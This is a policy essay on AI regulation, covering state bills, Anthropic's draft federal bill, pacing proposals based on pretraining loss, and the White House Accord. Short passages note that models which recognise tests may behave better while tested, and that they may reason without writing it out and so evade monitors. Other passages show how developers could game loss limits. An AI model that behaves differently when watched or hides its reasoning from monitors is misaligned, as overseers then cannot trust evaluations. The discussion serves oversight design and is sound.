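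OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Two former OpenAI researchers replied that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that legislators had proposed some. Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic initially said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it, and asked them to remove the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After they made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

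Amodei has since explained his mixed feelings, writing that a rigid list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter, and that Anthropic had seen this happen under its own safety framework. This is a reasonable worry about a law written before anyone knew what the dangers would look like. But in 2024 Anthropic wanted to remove the power to act before harm, and two years later it requested something close to that power.

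SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August to propose that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal testing or the European code of practice. Google left most of the public argument to trade groups, which opposed the bill.

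During that debate OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, whose organisation, Encode, was campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was investigating Encode's part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which Encode had filed a brief. Even so, demanding messages about pending legislation is hard to reconcile with welcoming public oversight.

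New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature's version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. So the two companies agreed most easily on laws that required what they mostly did already. Such laws still help because they also apply to developers that publish nothing, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by supporting them.

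The companies disagreed more sharply about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the Trump administration to preempt state rules on frontier AI. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic opposed a measure that would have saved it money and that its two main rivals had broadly asked for. This is the best evidence in its lobbying record for the defenders' reading.

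Political spending shows the same divide. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, campaigns for light national rules and against strict state ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of its main backers, using his own money rather than the company's. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

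These donations suggest that some industry leaders disagreed about regulation enough to fund opposite sides. Commercial success let Anthropic campaign for state laws, but it also let one of OpenAI's founders campaign against them with a fund several times larger.

### A power to block releases

In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for rules that went well beyond transparency, like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes before airlines can fly them. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a release. He also wanted protections against political favouritism, and promised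 "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses.

The government already had a cruder version of this power. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the models did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes what followed as licensing in practice, although the President's executive order on testing disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want a predictable procedure.

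Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each company periodically. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

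The draft was weaker than Amodei's proposal in two ways. It left automated AI research, the fourth danger on his June list, out of the grounds for blocking a model. It also would have required the government to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that a plane is safe before it can carry passengers. The requirement of "imminent" risk would make the government's case harder to prove. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths over several years, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but the developer could argue that the risk was not imminent.

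Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic had always said that leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, and Hashim thought it had used that influence to serve its business interests. This is a direct objection to the reinforcement claim, because influence earned through sales improves safety only if the company lobbies for the right policies.

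Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied for the company, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not represent everything Anthropic wanted. He said that any preemption of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to revise the text so that states kept more power over evaluators and over a developer's ability to shut a model down. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly but apply a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse the power. He noted that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

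Cimino also wrote that the bill would leave the government's export controls and national security powers alone. If so, Hashim's worry is weaker, although a company in court could argue that Congress meant the new procedure to take priority over those powers. Mowshowitz was not persuaded by Cimino's other arguments. He thought the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He pointed out that even workplace safety law allows an emergency court order without notice to the employer. An evaluator chosen by the developer might also be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

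*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the promised changes within four days of the leak. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei was writing by the end of November that a federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the bill should not protect companies from lawsuits. Public criticism seems to have changed Anthropic's position, or at least made the company state it more exactly. But legislators saw the weaker version first, and it came from the company best known for wanting strict rules.

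### Pacing by the clock and pacing by thresholds

A power to block releases does nothing about a model that a company uses only for its own research. The pacing proposals are meant to cover that gap. Amodei called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His November essay proposes five principles for legislation:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models, as SB 53 already requires to some extent.
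- They must submit to testing and auditing.
- They must host embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The frontier as a whole must advance at a deliberate pace.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop better ones is a small version of the speed limit. Its researchers keep using the older model in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra progress the new model would have contributed in that time.

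Suppose the old model makes research go *a* times as fast as people alone, and the new model makes it go *b* times as fast. A wait of *w* days then delays the next model by w × (1 − a/b) days. If the old model doubles the speed and the new one triples it, a 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 5 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei has called for would delay it by 20. If the new model multiplied the speed by six instead, the 14-day wait would delay the next model by more than 9 days. The rule therefore has more effect when models are improving each other quickly, which is when a speed limit is most useful.

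In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would depend on thresholds rather than time, and could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

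A time limit is easy to check and needs no agreement about what counts as safe, but it expires whether or not anyone has fixed anything. A threshold could in principle hold a company back for years, but someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. As Constantin noted, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the text so far, though a later proposal could still include numbers.

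Google DeepMind has not published a pacing scheme in comparable detail. The closest equivalent is the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July, which would test models before release but would not slow work on a model that a company kept for its own research. When Bloomberg asked him in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said, "I think so." His position is compatible with either scheme.

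### Antitrust law and the problem of checking

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks like a clear example. Good motives are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company would have to make a similar argument to defend a joint slowdown as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

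Companies have options that carry less legal risk than a pact. Each can make its own promise, as Anthropic did with its 14 days, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes OpenAI's idea as one that companies could "individually" use. Separate promises are weaker than a pact, though, since a company can withdraw its own whenever it likes. Companies can also set common technical standards for tests, which courts treat more leniently than limits on output. Or they can lobby together for a law requiring the limits, and such a law would solve the legal problem.

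Companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse. The law mainly prevents the arrangement they say they need most, in which each accepts a limit only if the others do. A company can still legally slow down alone, publish its measurements or support a bill.

Even a lawful agreement would fail if nobody could tell whether the companies were keeping it. Weapons inspectors can count missiles, but outsiders can see little of AI training. For years regulators relied on computing power as a substitute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this appealed to them because better models needed ever more chips and electricity, which governments could track, and because the size of a training run roughly predicted what the model could do.

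Using training computation to identify frontier models is now failing. The California and New York laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 calculations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer to train, and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of statements by Kaplan and McCandlish. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold one-tenth as high. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that objection looks stronger two years later.

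### OpenAI publishes its loss history

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026). He also published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that drawback.

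A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text that the model has not seen. For example, if the model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61, and the average is about 0.92. Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale, as e raised to that loss. Here it is e^0.92, or about 2.5, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.5 possibilities.

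GPT-4o's loss on this scale was 0.904, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.5 equally likely choices to about 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. His proposed limits would hold until researchers reached a definite milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

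That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Starting from the November model, OpenAI would take between one and a half and two and a half years to reach the range at the old rate. If it improved at the newer rate, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, so an industry that needs a year to agree on a limit would probably agree too late.

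The measurement has weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and that the philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out.

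Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word. Suppose two companies' models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage. A company that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 150 reports 0.60. If the limit applied to unadjusted loss per token, the second company would appear much closer to it. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this is easy, and they are right that dividing by the number of characters would remove most of the distortion. But somebody has to choose the test text and the adjustment, and each company will know which choice favors it.

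### Anthropic answers with its own

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Calvin, who had no inside knowledge, suspected that Anthropic had redacted equivalent numbers from METR's report on the company. Anthropic published its loss history on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI did. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that he was "responding in kind".

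The race to the top worked here, with OpenAI leading. OpenAI disclosed something commercially sensitive, outsiders asked why Anthropic had not, and Anthropic soon did the same. The exchange also counts against Zarkesh's fear that distrust would keep the two companies talking past each other, since their chief scientists were now arguing over a shared measure using published data. If Calvin guessed correctly, it also weakens Anthropic's case for some of its redactions, because Anthropic published figures that it had withheld as too sensitive a month before, in early November. Google does not appear to have released a loss history.

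According to 机器之心, the loss measured for Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for a model used internally in November. These numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's, which come from OpenAI's private code. On Anthropic's version of a public capability index, the internal model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, a difference that limits on public release would not have changed.

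Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be before the later stages of training. He gives three reasons why it makes an incomplete basis for a limit. The most straightforward is that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's own models illustrate this:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
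|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to the same jump from GPT-4o to o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's next reason is that companies could distort pretraining loss once it became a limit. Under a cap, a developer would want its loss to look higher than it is. It could change how it finishes pretraining, or train partly for a different objective, without making the final product worse. Customers don't choose products by pretraining loss, so a bad figure wouldn't reduce sales. To get a poor score on a broad test of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor can catch a lie more easily than a change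 in training.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could evade a limit based on measured loss. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is cheating or ordinary research. Auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, which is much more access than most outside evaluators have had.

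The last reason is that a cap on pretraining alone could make AI less safe. Companies would start from smaller models and push reinforcement learning harder. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and if one of them rewards bad behaviour, heavy optimisation strengthens it. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

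Four models are very little evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the tests than it otherwise would. Kaplan also considers the opposite danger, which worries OpenAI, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning. He thinks the models used as monitors can improve at the same rate. He may be right, but this assumes that developers can trust the monitors, which come from the same kind of training.

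Anthropic also has an interest in this argument. It had just built a model with a much lower loss than anything it sells, so a cap on pretraining could seriously hurt its business. But researchers without a frontier model to sell accept much of the criticism. Larsen and colleagues think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They add that companies would keep discovering and stockpiling better methods under a cap. If the cap then lapsed or someone stole the methods, capability could jump most of the way back to the old trend.

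They nevertheless favour a loss limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and give the industry a rule to improve. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather limit the computing power that companies use or delay the use of new models. Larsen and colleagues point out that those schemes also build up a stock of idle chips or finished models waiting for use. The buildup of progress behind a limit is therefore a reason to lift the limit gradually, but only a weak reason to prefer having none.

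Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of finished models' ability, their skill at evading monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still direct. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and a waiting period would give them time to do so. This combination is harder to cheat than loss alone, but also harder to write into law, because companies can dispute each measure separately.

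### The White House Accord

Altman linked the loss proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, saying that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals. AI companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title does not limit the accord to systems smarter than people. The signatories agreed to develop standards and best practices for safety, and Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators.

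On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for AI companies' safety commitments. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The agreement covers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and gives them a common timetable, which none of their own proposals had done.

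All of these commitments are voluntary. A company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the President but no law, though it might still face consequences. The states suing OpenAI already accuse it of making false claims about safety, and a broken public commitment would give them another such claim to cite. The administration also showed in June that it could take a company's best models off the market by other means. This informal pressure may be strong, but it depends on what the administration wants and whether it dislikes a company for unrelated reasons.

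The President's signature doesn't settle the antitrust question either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Hiring auditors and agreeing on internal controls should raise few objections. If the companies used the same forum to agree on a maximum capability or a delay between models, they would probably want Congress to authorise the agreement first.
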